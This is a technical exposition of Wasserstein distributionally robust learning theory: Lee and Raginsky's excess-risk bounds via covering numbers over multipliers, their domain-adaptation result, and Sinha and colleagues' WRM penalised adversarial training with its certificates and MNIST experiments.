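A learner would like to choose $\lambda$ after seeing the data. To allow this, Lee and Raginsky apply the bound to $\lambda=1,2,3,\dots$ and demand a little more confidence at each step. Replacing $t$ by $t+\sqrt{\log k}$ at $\lambda=k$ divides the failure probability by at least $k^2$, and the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is less than 2. Any other $\lambda$ can be rounded up to the next integer. Rounding up never increases the penalised loss, and it adds at most $\rho^p$ to the term $\lambda\rho^p$. This is their Theorem 1: with probability at least $1-2e^{-2t^2}$, for every $f$ in $F$,

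$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{(\lambda+1)\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}+M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(\lambda+1)}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

The same inequality holds with $P$ and $P_n$ exchanged.

The theorem does not require smoothness, so it covers discontinuous losses. Large multipliers add little to its bound. For the hypothesis $f_1$, whose loss jumps from 0 to 10, reducing $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.000002 raises the optimal multiplier from 50 to 5,000, but raises the logarithmic term only from about $20/\sqrt n$ to about $29/\sqrt n$.

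The theorem has two drawbacks. The extra $\rho^p$ from rounding does not shrink as the sample grows, although a finer grid of multipliers would reduce it in exchange for a small logarithmic increase elsewhere in the bound. The bound also depends on the data, so its value is known only after training and it does not give a convergence rate in advance.

### Covering the multipliers as well

For a guarantee that holds before any data arrive, Lee and Raginsky treat $\lambda$ as one more parameter of the class. Suppose that all relevant multipliers lie in an interval $[0,\Lambda]$. Changing $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$ changes the penalty for a move by $|\lambda-\lambda'|\,d(z,z')^p$, which is at most $|\lambda-\lambda'|\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p$. Combined with the effect of changing $f$, this gives

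$$\big|\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)-\varphi_{\lambda',f'}(z)\big|\le\|f-f'\|_\infty+\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p\,|\lambda-\lambda'|\quad\text{for every } z.$$

To cover the class $\Phi$ of penalised losses at scale $u$, allow an error of $u/2$ for each part. Take a cover of $F$ at scale $u/2$, take a grid on the interval at scale $u/(2\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p)$, and form all pairs:

$$N(\Phi,u)\le N\!\left(F,\tfrac u2\right)\cdot N\!\left([0,\Lambda],\tfrac{u}{2\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p}\right).$$

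The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and $\sqrt{a+b}\le\sqrt a+\sqrt b$ then splits Dudley's integral in two. The integral for $F$ equals $2C(F)$, since it runs over $u/2$ instead of $u$. An interval of length $\Lambda$ needs at most $\Lambda/s$ points at scale $s\le\Lambda/2$ and a single point at larger scales, so the integral for the multipliers is at most

$$2\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p\int_0^{1/2}\sqrt{\log(1/v)}\,dv\approx1.26\,\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p.$$

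Lee and Raginsky round the factor 1.26 up to 2. The Rademacher complexity of the penalised losses is then at most

$$\mathfrak R_n(\Phi)\le\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\Big(C(F)+\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p\Big).$$

The robust learning bound has twice the $C(F)$ contribution of the ordinary learning bound, plus a term proportional to the length of the longest multiplier interval needed in the proof. The radius can affect the bound only through $\Lambda$.

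### How large the multiplier can be

If every loss in $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the optimal multiplier is at most $L\rho^{-(p-1)}$. The proof compares two bounds on the worst-case risk around a distribution $Q$, which may be $P$ or $P_n$. Let $\lambda$ be the optimal multiplier for $f$. The penalised loss is never below $f$, so the dual formula gives

$$R_\rho(Q,f)=\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_Q\,\varphi_{\lambda,f}\ge\lambda\rho^p+R(Q,f).$$

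An adversary with radius $\rho$ can raise the risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss by at most $L\rho$. Hence $\lambda\rho^p\le L\rho$, and dividing by $\rho^p$ gives the claimed bound $\lambda\le L\rho^{1-p}$.

Lee and Raginsky derive the same $L\rho$ in the dual problem. A move of length $t$ gains at most $Lt-\lambda t^p$ after the penalty. For $p>1$ and the trial value $\lambda=L/(p\rho^{p-1})$, this bound is largest at $t=\rho$. The penalty for that move cancels the term $\lambda\rho^p$, which leaves a total gain of at most $L\rho$.

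For the linear loss on the real line with $p=2$, the optimal multiplier is $L/(2\rho)$, half of what the bound allows, but the bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose the space has only two points, a distance $a$ apart, with losses 0 and $La$, and all the mass starts at the point with loss 0. Moving a unit of mass adds $a^p$ to the transport cost and $La$ to the expected loss, so the multiplier is $La^{-(p-1)}$ for every radius below $a$. The bound approaches this value as $\rho$ approaches $a$.

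With $\Lambda=L\rho^{-(p-1)}$, symmetrisation and concentration give Theorem 2 of Lee and Raginsky. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P,f^*)\le\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $p=1$, the bound on the excess risk does not depend on the radius and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A learner guarding against a drift of 0.02 in ten dimensions therefore no longer needs to enlarge the radius to account for sampling error. The dimension affects the bound only through $C(F)$, $L$ and the diameter.

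For $p>1$, the multiplier term grows without limit as $\rho$ shrinks to 0. With $p=2$, cutting the radius to a tenth makes the term ten times larger, and offsetting this takes a hundred times as many examples. Yet at $\rho=0$ the adversary cannot change the distribution, and the ordinary bound of order $C(F)/\sqrt n$ applies.

Sinha and colleagues train with a fixed multiplier instead of a fixed radius. To approximate training at a chosen radius, Lee and Raginsky suggest running such a method on a fine grid of multipliers in the interval $[0,L\rho^{-(p-1)}]$.

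### Is the blow-up at small radii real?

For Lipschitz losses it is not. The worst-case risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $L\rho$, so

$$R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P_n,f)\le R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)+L\rho,$$

and the right-hand side approaches the ordinary gap as $\rho$ goes to 0.

Much of the excess comes from treating the penalised losses as if they could differ by as much as $\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p$. In fact they all lie between 0 and $M$, so one function covers the whole class at any scale above $M$, and Dudley's integral can stop there. If $\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p\ge M$, this changes the multiplier term in the excess-risk bound to

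$$\frac{24M}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+\log\frac{2\Lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p}{M}}.$$

With $L=M=\mathrm{diam}(Z)=1$, $p=2$ and $\rho=0.01$, the original term is $4{,}800/\sqrt n$ and the shortened integral gives about $60/\sqrt n$. The new term still grows logarithmically in $1/\rho$, much like the logarithmic term in Theorem 1. Tu, Zhang and Tao addressed the small-radius problem soon afterwards in their work on pointwise attacks.

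Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, avoid multipliers by comparing two balls of the same radius through the distance between their centres. For losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the example, they bound the difference in worst-case risk by $W_p(P_n,P)$ times a coefficient that measures the slope of the loss and does not depend on the radius, even for $p>1$. But $W_p(P_n,P)$ shrinks slowly in high dimensions, so this bound has the slow rate that covering-number bounds avoid. For ten-dimensional data and $p=2$, their rate is $n^{-1/10}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

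### When only one hypothesis is smooth

A common Lipschitz constant for the whole class is a strong requirement. A rich class may contain hypotheses with very steep losses that a robust learner would never select. Lee and Raginsky therefore replace the condition with one about a single hypothesis. They assume that $F$ contains some $g$ with

$$g(z)\le C_0\,d(z,z_0)^p\quad\text{for all } z,$$

for some constant $C_0$ and some reference point $z_0$. In regression with squared loss and $p=2$, the predictor that always outputs 0 qualifies. Its loss $y^2$ is at most the squared distance from $(x,y)$ to any point whose label is 0, so $C_0=1$.

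One such hypothesis is enough because the proof only needs to control $\hat\lambda$, the multiplier of the hypothesis that the learner selects. Penalised losses are never negative, so $\hat\lambda\rho^p\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$. The learner prefers $\hat f$ to $g$, so $R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\le R_\rho(P_n,g)$. And an adversary can only do limited damage to $g$. Moving an example from $z$ to $z'$ puts it at most $d(z,z')+d(z,z_0)$ away from $z_0$, and $(a+b)^p\le2^{p-1}(a^p+b^p)$, so

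$$\hat\lambda\rho^p\le R_\rho(P_n,g)\le C_0\,2^{p-1}\big(\rho^p+\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p\big).$$

Dividing by $\rho^p$ bounds the interval, and the product cover gives Theorem 3. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P,f^*)\le\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{24\,C_0(2\,\mathrm{diam}(Z))^p}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\Big(\frac{\mathrm{diam}(Z)}{\rho}\Big)^p\right)+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

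The condition on $g$ is stricter than necessary because it requires $g$ to have zero loss at $z_0$. The hypothesis whose loss is 1 everywhere fails this condition but works just as well as a baseline. With this baseline, the learner never selects a hypothesis whose worst-case risk on the sample exceeds 1, so the selected multiplier is at most $1/0.02=50$ when $\rho=0.02$ and $p=1$. Even without a baseline, no worst-case risk exceeds $M$, so $\hat\lambda\le M/\rho^p$. A smooth hypothesis gives a tighter bound when its worst-case risk is well below $M$.

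The table gives the multiplier term in both theorems as a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$, with $L$, $C_0$ and the diameter all equal to 1.

| Radius $\rho$ | All losses Lipschitz, $p=1$ | All losses Lipschitz, $p=2$ | One smooth hypothesis, $p=1$ | One smooth hypothesis, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 96 | 144 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 480 | 528 | 9,696 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 4,800 | 4,848 | 960,096 |

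If only one hypothesis is required to be smooth, the bound depends on the radius even for $p=1$, and this weaker assumption makes the bound much looser at small radii.

### Why a larger budget can make learning easier

In every column of the table but one, the term falls as the radius grows. The theorems bound the gap between the learner's risk and that of the best hypothesis at the same radius. A stronger adversary always causes at least as much loss, but this gap can shrink while both risks rise.

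If $\rho\ge\mathrm{diam}(Z)$, the ball around any distribution contains every distribution on the space. The worst-case risk of $f$ is then its maximum loss around both $P$ and $P_n$, so the gap is zero and the learner could pick the best hypothesis without any data. The resulting guarantee would be of little use, because the learner would have minimised only the loss at the worst example. The bounds do not fully reflect the zero gap, since the term $48\,C(F)/\sqrt n$ remains at every radius.

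At smaller radii, the multiplier $\lambda$ produces a milder version of the same effect. The worst-case risk is concave in the transport budget, so its slope, $\lambda$, falls as the budget grows. When $\lambda$ is low, the penalty for moving an example is small, and the adversary can send it to nearly the same high-loss points wherever it starts. The penalised loss varies by at most $\lambda\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p$ between starting points, so its averages under $P$ and $P_n$ are almost the same. When $\lambda$ is high, the penalised loss depends closely on where the example lies, and estimating its average requires more information about $P$.

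Lee and Raginsky describe the radius as a regularization parameter that excludes hypotheses whose losses rise sharply near the data. They also warn that a larger radius widens the difference between worst-case and ordinary risk. The term that falls as the radius grows therefore doesn't justify training with a larger radius than the expected drift requires.

### The bounds in numbers

Corollary 1 applies Theorem 2 with $p=1$ to the single-neuron network, whose loss is $(y-s(w\cdot x))^2$ for a weight vector $w$ in the unit ball. Inputs have length at most $r_0$, and labels lie in $[-B,B]$. Writing $s_0$ for the largest absolute value of the nonlinearity $s$ and $s_1$ for its largest slope, Lee and Raginsky bound the excess risk by

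$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt n}+3(s_0+B)^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constant $C_1$ is the sum of the entropy term and the multiplier term of Theorem 2:

$$C_1=72\,D\sqrt d+48\,L\,\Delta.$$

Here $D=2r_0s_1(s_0+B)$ is the constant in the covering number of the class, $L=\sqrt8\,(1+s_1)(s_0+B)$ is a Lipschitz constant for its losses, and $\Delta=2\sqrt{r_0^2+B^2}$ bounds the diameter of the space.

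Suppose $d=10$ and $r_0$, $B$, $s_0$ and $s_1$ all equal 1. Then $C_1$ is about 2,450, with 911 from the entropy integral and 1,536 from the multipliers. No loss in this class exceeds 4, so the bound is informative only when it is below 4. The term $C_1/\sqrt n$ alone falls to 4 at about 374,000 examples and to 0.1 at about 600 million. At 374,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the confidence term adds less than 0.03.

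For the same class, the entropy term of the ordinary bound falls below 4 at about 13,000 examples, so the robust guarantee requires roughly 29 times as much data. Part of the difference comes from loose constants. A Lipschitz constant of 5.7 is enough here, while Lee and Raginsky use 11.3. With the smaller constant, and with a factor of 1.26 instead of 2 in the multiplier integral, the threshold drops from 374,000 examples to about 121,000, which is still a lot for a model with ten weights.

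Corollary 2 covers a much larger class, the predictors in a ball of radius $r$ in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of a Gaussian kernel with width $\sigma$. These functions are smooth, but no finite set of parameters describes them all. By an estimate of Cucker and Zhou, $\log N$ grows only like $(\log(r/u))^{d+1}$ as the scale $u$ shrinks. The entropy integral is therefore finite, and the excess risk again shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

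The constant, however, contains the factor

$$\left(32+\frac{2560\,d\,r_0^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

When $r$, $r_0$, $B$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 22 billion examples for one-dimensional inputs, and more than $10^{57}$ for ten-dimensional inputs. The corollary establishes a rate for a nonparametric class under distributional attack, but its bound is too large to be informative for any realistic sample size.

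Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) later applied the product-cover idea to deep networks in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*. They state the same two facts about the penalised loss, that it changes by at most a constant times the sup-norm change in the predictor and by at most $\mathrm{diam}(Z)^p$ times the change in the multiplier. They study ReLU networks with a norm constraint on the weights that keeps each network's Lipschitz constant at or below $K$. For width $w$ and depth $\ell$, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order $w^2\ell\,\log(1+K\ell/u)$ on bounded inputs.

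Liu and colleagues also ask for more than Lee and Raginsky did. Their learner competes with all functions of a given smoothness $\alpha$, including functions that no network in the class represents exactly. Up to constants, the expected excess distributional risk is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{w^2\ell\,\log(K\ell)}{n}}\,\log n\;+\;K^{-\alpha/(d+1)}\;+\;\rho K.$$

A larger $K$ lets the networks approximate the target function more closely, which lowers the middle term, but it also allows steeper slopes, which an adversary can exploit. With the best choice of network size, the rate is $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$ up to logarithmic factors, if the radius shrinks fast enough. For ten input variables and $\alpha=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/23}$, so halving the error requires about eight million times as much data, and the radius must shrink at least as fast as $n^{-12/23}$. At a fixed radius, the bound does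 not converge to zero, because $K$ must grow for the approximation to improve, and the term $\rho K$ grows with it.

### Learning for a different domain

Lee and Raginsky also address the problem that motivated their work, in which a model is trained on one domain and used on another. The learner has $n$ labelled examples from a source distribution $P$ and $m$ unlabelled inputs from a target distribution $Q$. It uses the unlabelled inputs to estimate how far apart the two domains are, sets the radius accordingly, and minimises the worst-case risk around the labelled sample.

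Unlabelled inputs show the distance between the two input distributions, but the radius has to cover the distance between $P$ and $Q$, which include the labels. These distances are equal if the drift moves each input $x$ to $T(x)$ without changing the distribution of its label, where $T$ is deterministic, invertible and an optimal transport map from the source inputs to the target inputs. Moving every labelled example $(x,y)$ to $(T(x),y)$ then turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any labels, so the distance between $P$ and $Q$ is no larger than the distance between the input distributions. It can't be smaller, because any plan that turns $P$ into $Q$ also has to move the source inputs onto the target inputs.

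A sensor that adds 0.1 to every reading satisfies the assumption, but one that reverses the sign of every reading may not. If the readings are symmetric around 0, reversing their signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so the estimated distance between the domains is close to zero. Yet an input that used to indicate one class may now indicate the other. The optimal transport map leaves every reading in place instead of reversing its sign. The learner cannot tell from unlabelled data whether the readings stayed the same or changed sign, so it has to rely on knowledge of how the drift arises.

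For $p=1$ and inputs in more than two dimensions, Theorem 4 sets the radius $\hat\rho$ to the distance between the two observed sets of inputs, plus allowances for sampling error of order $n^{-1/d}$ and $m^{-1/d}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned hypothesis satisfies

$$R(Q,\hat f)-\min_{f\in F}R(Q,f)\le2L\hat\rho+\frac{48\,C(F)+48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)}{\sqrt n}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

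The term $2L\hat\rho$ arises because two distributions in a ball of radius $\hat\rho$ can be up to $2\hat\rho$ apart. The result bounds how much the learner's ordinary risk on the target domain exceeds that of the best hypothesis for that domain. Unlike earlier bounds for domain adaptation, it does not include the learner's risk on the source domain or a measure of how much the best hypotheses for the two domains disagree.

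More data cannot reduce $2L\hat\rho$ below $2L$ times the true distance between the domains. The learner must also estimate a Wasserstein distance from samples, so the allowances in $\hat\rho$ introduce the slow rate $n^{-1/d}$, which is absent when the radius is fixed.

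## Penalised training with a computable certificate, 2017 to 2018

Lee and Raginsky's guarantees concern a learner that minimises the worst-case risk over a ball of given radius, which is generally intractable for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues, working at the same time, obtained a tractable problem by fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ before training instead of the radius. They minimise the average penalised loss on the sample, $\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}$, with squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost.

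The training objective penalises the adversary by $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance instead of setting a fixed budget. The adversary moves each example as far as the added loss justifies, so the radius the learner has guarded against is known only after training. Because the transport cost is a squared distance, $p=2$ and a radius of $\rho$ corresponds to a cost budget of $\rho^2$.

### Why a large multiplier helps

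To evaluate the penalised loss at an example $z$, the learner has to find the destination $z'$ that maximises $f(z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^2$. A network's loss can have many local peaks as a function of its input, and gradient ascent may stop at a poor one. The penalty can remove this difficulty if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved. The second derivative of $f$ is then at most $H$ in every direction, while that of $\lambda\|z'-z\|^2$ is $2\lambda$. Their difference has second derivative at most $H-2\lambda$. If $\lambda>H/2$, the function to maximise is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. (Sinha and colleagues state the threshold as $H$, because they assume only that the cost has curvature 1, and squared distance has curvature 2.)

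The loss $f(z)=1-\cos z$ on the real line has $H=1$. For an example at $z=0$ with $\lambda=1$, the penalised loss has its only peak at 0, so the adversary leaves the example in place. With $\lambda=0.1$, it has two peaks, near $-2.6$ and $2.6$, where its value is about 1.18. Gradient ascent from 0 finds neither peak because the slope at 0 is zero, so it returns a penalised loss of 0.

The condition on $\lambda$ also limits the robustness the method can guarantee. At an interior maximum, the gradient of the loss equals $2\lambda(z'-z)$, so if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, the adversary can move an example at most $L/(2\lambda)$. This distance is less than $L/H$ because $\lambda>H/2$. The computational guarantee therefore covers only radii below $L/H$, which may be very small for a loss with high curvature.

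Networks built from rectified linear units, which compute $\max(0,x)$, have kinks and thus no finite $H$. Finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for some of these networks, a result Sinha and colleagues take essentially from Katz and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat part of the rectifier with an exponential curve. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) objected to smoothness assumptions of this kind and found that existing certificates often do not scale to large datasets and modern networks. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, instead randomised the model's input and certified its accuracy under a bounded Wasserstein shift.

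### The training algorithm

Each step of training does three things:

1. Draw an example $z$ from the training data.
2. Starting from $z$, run gradient ascent on $f(z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^2$ to find an approximate peak. In the experiments this takes 15 steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed example with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights a small step against it.

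The third step holds the peak fixed, even though it moves when the weights change. This is correct to first order because a small shift away from a peak barely changes the value. Strong concavity also ensures that the peak is unique and moves smoothly with the weights, so the penalised loss has a well-behaved gradient.

Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues uses this to give a convergence guarantee for losses that need not be convex in the weights. Over $T$ steps, the average squared gradient of the objective falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, as is usual for stochastic gradient descent, down to a floor proportional to the error of the inner maximisation. The procedure takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

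### The certificate on the training sample

After training, let $z_i^*$ be the peak that the adversary finds from the example $z_i$. The achieved robustness level is the root mean square distance of these moves:

$$\hat\rho_n(f)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i^*-z_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

At this radius the learner knows the worst-case risk around the sample exactly. The moved examples form a distribution within distance $\hat\rho_n(f)$ of $P_n$, and by the definition of the penalised loss their average loss is

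$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i^*)=\lambda\,\hat\rho_n(f)^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}.$$

By duality, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the risk of every distribution in the ball. The moved sample is therefore a worst case, and its average loss is the certificate.

For any radius $\rho$ other than $\hat\rho_n(f)$, the certificate $\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ is still an upper bound on the worst-case risk, but usually a loose one. The worst-case risk is a concave function of $\rho^2$, and the certificate for a fixed $\lambda$ is a straight line of slope $\lambda$ that touches this curve at $\hat\rho_n(f)^2$. For a linear loss of slope $L$ on the real line, every example moves by $L/(2\lambda)$, so $\hat\rho_n=L/(2\lambda)$, and the certificate exceeds the worst-case risk by $\lambda(\rho-\hat\rho_n)^2$. With $L=1$ and $\lambda=5$, the achieved level $\hat\rho_n$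 is 0.1.

| Radius $\rho$ | Increase in worst-case risk over ordinary risk | Increase according to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

For radius 0.5, a learner would get a better certificate by recomputing it with $\lambda=1$. Whether the learner can choose this value after seeing the data depends on how the multiplier $\lambda$ enters the statistical guarantee.

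### Theorem 3 and its proof

Theorem 3 extends the certificate from the sample to the population. For losses of size at most $M$, it asserts that with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, simultaneously for all $f$ in $F$, all $\rho\ge0$ and all $\lambda\ge0$,

$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_{\lambda,f}+\epsilon_n(t),$$

$$\epsilon_n(t)=b_1\lambda\sqrt{\frac Mn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(F,Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

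where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants. At the achieved level, the first two terms on the right equal the worst-case risk around the sample, so

$$R_{\hat\rho_n(f)}(P,f)\le R_{\hat\rho_n(f)}(P_n,f)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

The proof, in Appendix C.4, first uses duality to show that $R_\rho(P,f)\le\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_P\varphi_{\lambda,f}$, which holds with certainty for every $f$, $\rho$ and $\lambda$. It then replaces $P$ by $P_n$ in the average penalised loss. The penalised loss stays within the same bounds as $f$, and the proof cites standard results on bounded differences, Rademacher complexity and entropy integrals to control $\varphi_{\lambda,f}$ over all $f$ in $F$ for one value of $\lambda$. The appendix does not cover the multipliers or take a union bound over them.

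The argument therefore establishes the inequality for a multiplier chosen before the data arrive, uniformly over hypotheses and radii. An earlier version of *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) claimed only this, stating the theorem for all $f$ and all $\rho\ge0$ with the multiplier fixed. The later version added "$\gamma\ge0$" (the paper's symbol for the multiplier) to the theorem but left the argument unchanged. To choose the multiplier $\lambda$ after seeing the data, a learner needs an extra step, such as Lee and Raginsky's search over integer multipliers. The certificate at the achieved level does not need this step. Its radius $\hat\rho_n(f)$ depends on the data, but the theorem covers all radii at once because $\rho$ enters only through the known term $\lambda\rho^2$.

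The error term has a separate problem. If we express every loss in units a hundred times larger, then $M$, $\lambda$ and all the risks shrink to a hundredth of their former values, but $\lambda\sqrt M$ shrinks to a thousandth. With $b_1$ fixed, a change of units could thus make the complexity of the class almost disappear from the bound, which cannot be right. The correct entropy term is the one in Lee and Raginsky's bound for a fixed multiplier, which is of order

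$$\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(F,Mu)}\,du,$$

without the factor $\lambda$. With this correction, Theorem 3 matches their bound up to constants.

Corollary 1 treats a class with $d$ parameters from a set $\Theta$ of finite diameter. Let the loss change by at most $D$ times the change in the parameters, and suppose that for one parameter choice it never exceeds $M_0$. Then all losses are at most $M=D\,\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)+M_0$, and the corollary gives

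$$\epsilon_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{dM}{n}}+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

The multiplier no longer appears in the formula, but $\sqrt M$ should again be $M$. With the constants of the standard bound, the first term is about $28M\sqrt{d/n}$. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows linearly with the number of parameters, even though the adversary chooses from an infinite-dimensional set of distributions.

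In a later extended version, written with Riccardo Volpi, Sinha and colleagues contrast this dependence with Lee and Raginsky's bounds, which they say rely on the slow convergence of the empirical distribution in Wasserstein distance. That description fits Lee and Raginsky's domain-adaptation bound, but their bounds for a fixed radius also use covering numbers.

### From training data to new data

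The achieved level is a property of the training sample, and a model might be stable around its training examples and unstable elsewhere. Theorem 4 limits how far the two can differ. Let $\hat\rho(f)^2$ be the average squared distance that the same adversary, paying the same $\lambda$, would move examples drawn from $P$. The proof shows that for any $s>0$,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in F}\big|\hat\rho_n(f)^2-\hat\rho(f)^2\big|\ge s\Big)\le 2\,N\!\Big(\Theta,\frac{(2\lambda-H)\,s}{4L_cG}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{ns^2}{32L_c^2r^2}\Big).$$

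Here all examples lie within distance $r$ of the origin, $L_c$ is a Lipschitz constant of the transport cost, and $G$ bounds how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the input changes with the parameters. This inequality comes from the theorem's proof and is easier to interpret than the printed theorem, which uses $t$ for both the deviation and the confidence level. For a $d$-dimensional parameter set, the difference is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

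The covering number here is that of the parameter set $\Theta$, not of the class of loss functions. This works because strong concavity ensures that a change in the parameters moves each maximizer by at most $G/(2\lambda-H)$ times the size of the change, so a fine enough grid of parameters approximates every adversary in the class. The grid must become finer as $\lambda$ approaches $H/2$, but for finite-dimensional $\Theta$ the logarithm of the covering number grows only logarithmically in $1/(2\lambda-H)$.

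Theorem 4 is about how far the adversary moves examples, while Theorem 3 is about how much loss it causes. Together they rule out a certificate that looks good on the training sample only because the adversary barely moves the training examples. For large samples, the achieved level is also positive unless the loss is flat in the input almost everywhere, because wherever the loss has a slope, a small move can raise it by more than the penalty for moving.

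### The synthetic and MNIST experiments

Sinha and colleagues call their procedure WRM and first tried it on points in the plane. The inputs followed a standard normal distribution, and the labels showed whether each point lay inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. They removed the points near the circle to leave a wide margin, and about 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class. The network had two hidden layers of four and two units, and the multiplier was 2. WRM pushed the boundary further out, away from the more numerous inner points, than ordinary training or the fast-gradient method, which perturbs each example by one step along the gradient. The boundary was nearly symmetric around the origin with ELUs but lopsided with rectified linear units, for which the theory gives no guarantee.

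The second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network had three convolutional layers with filters of 8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 pixels, ELU activations, and a fully connected layer before the softmax output. The multiplier was 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of a training image, or about 0.37. Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with four other networks. One was trained ordinarily, and the other three were trained against the fast-gradient method, its iterated version, and projected gradient ascent, which returns each perturbed image to a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ after every step. They set $\varepsilon$ to WRM's achieved level, the root-mean-square distance that its adversary moved the images, so a rival's adversary could move every image that far.

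All five networks classified at least 99% of unperturbed test images correctly. Under 15-step projected-gradient attacks, in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm, every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM was the most robust at the modest budgets of the main experiment. For a given penalty on perturbations, the adversary also moved test images much less against WRM than against the other networks, in some comparisons by orders of magnitude, which indicates that WRM's loss has smaller gradients near the data. The projected-gradient attacks have a pointwise budget, so they test how well distributional training carries over to that threat model.

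The theory covered this experiment only in part. Sinha and colleagues checked for strong concavity by computing second derivatives at the training images, and the condition held at 98% of them. It may still fail at other points the adversary could reach. Where it fails, gradient ascent may miss the worst perturbation, and the computed certificate may be too low.

They also plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss on test data. The certificate stayed above that loss and, on the synthetic data, nearly equalled it close to the achieved level, as expected from the tangent-line argument. The plots support the duality argument and suggest that training and test samples behave alike in these experiments. They do not show that the full bound of Theorem 3 is small, because they omit the statistical error term $\epsilon_n(t)$.

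When the multiplier was halved, the second-derivative test failed for more than 10% of the training images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with rival methods trained against maximum-norm perturbations. When the training budget was large, WRM still did better on unperturbed images and under imperceptible attacks, but it did worse under large attacks, especially in the maximum norm. In the 2017 abstract, they had claimed that WRM matches or outperforms heuristic approaches. After adding these experiments, they limited the claim to imperceptible perturbations.

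Another test changed the environment instead of perturbing individual inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent learned to balance a pole on a cart in episodes of at most 400 steps, while an adversary shifted the simulated states subject to a penalty with a fixed weight. When the pole was twice as heavy as in training, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary agent 150. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 398.5 and 190. Sinha and colleagues did not compare WRM with the fast-gradient method here, because the radius varies with the agent's policy and so there is no natural choice of $\varepsilon$. The extended version also tested larger image classifiers.

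### A certificate for the test set

Sinha and colleagues concede that their statistical bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, because the bounds depend on covering numbers and dimension. With $M=1$ and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the first term of the corrected corollary falls below 1 only for models with at most about 75 parameters. For a network with 10,000 weights, this term is about 11.5, although no loss exceeds 1.

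They offer an inequality that avoids covering numbers by applying duality directly to a test set. Write $P_{\text{test}}$ for the empirical distribution of $m$ test examples $(x_i,y_i)$. For every $\rho\ge0$ and $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\sup_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\rho}f(x',y_i)\;\le\;R_\rho(P_{\text{test}},f)\;\le\;\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}\varphi_{\lambda,f}.$$

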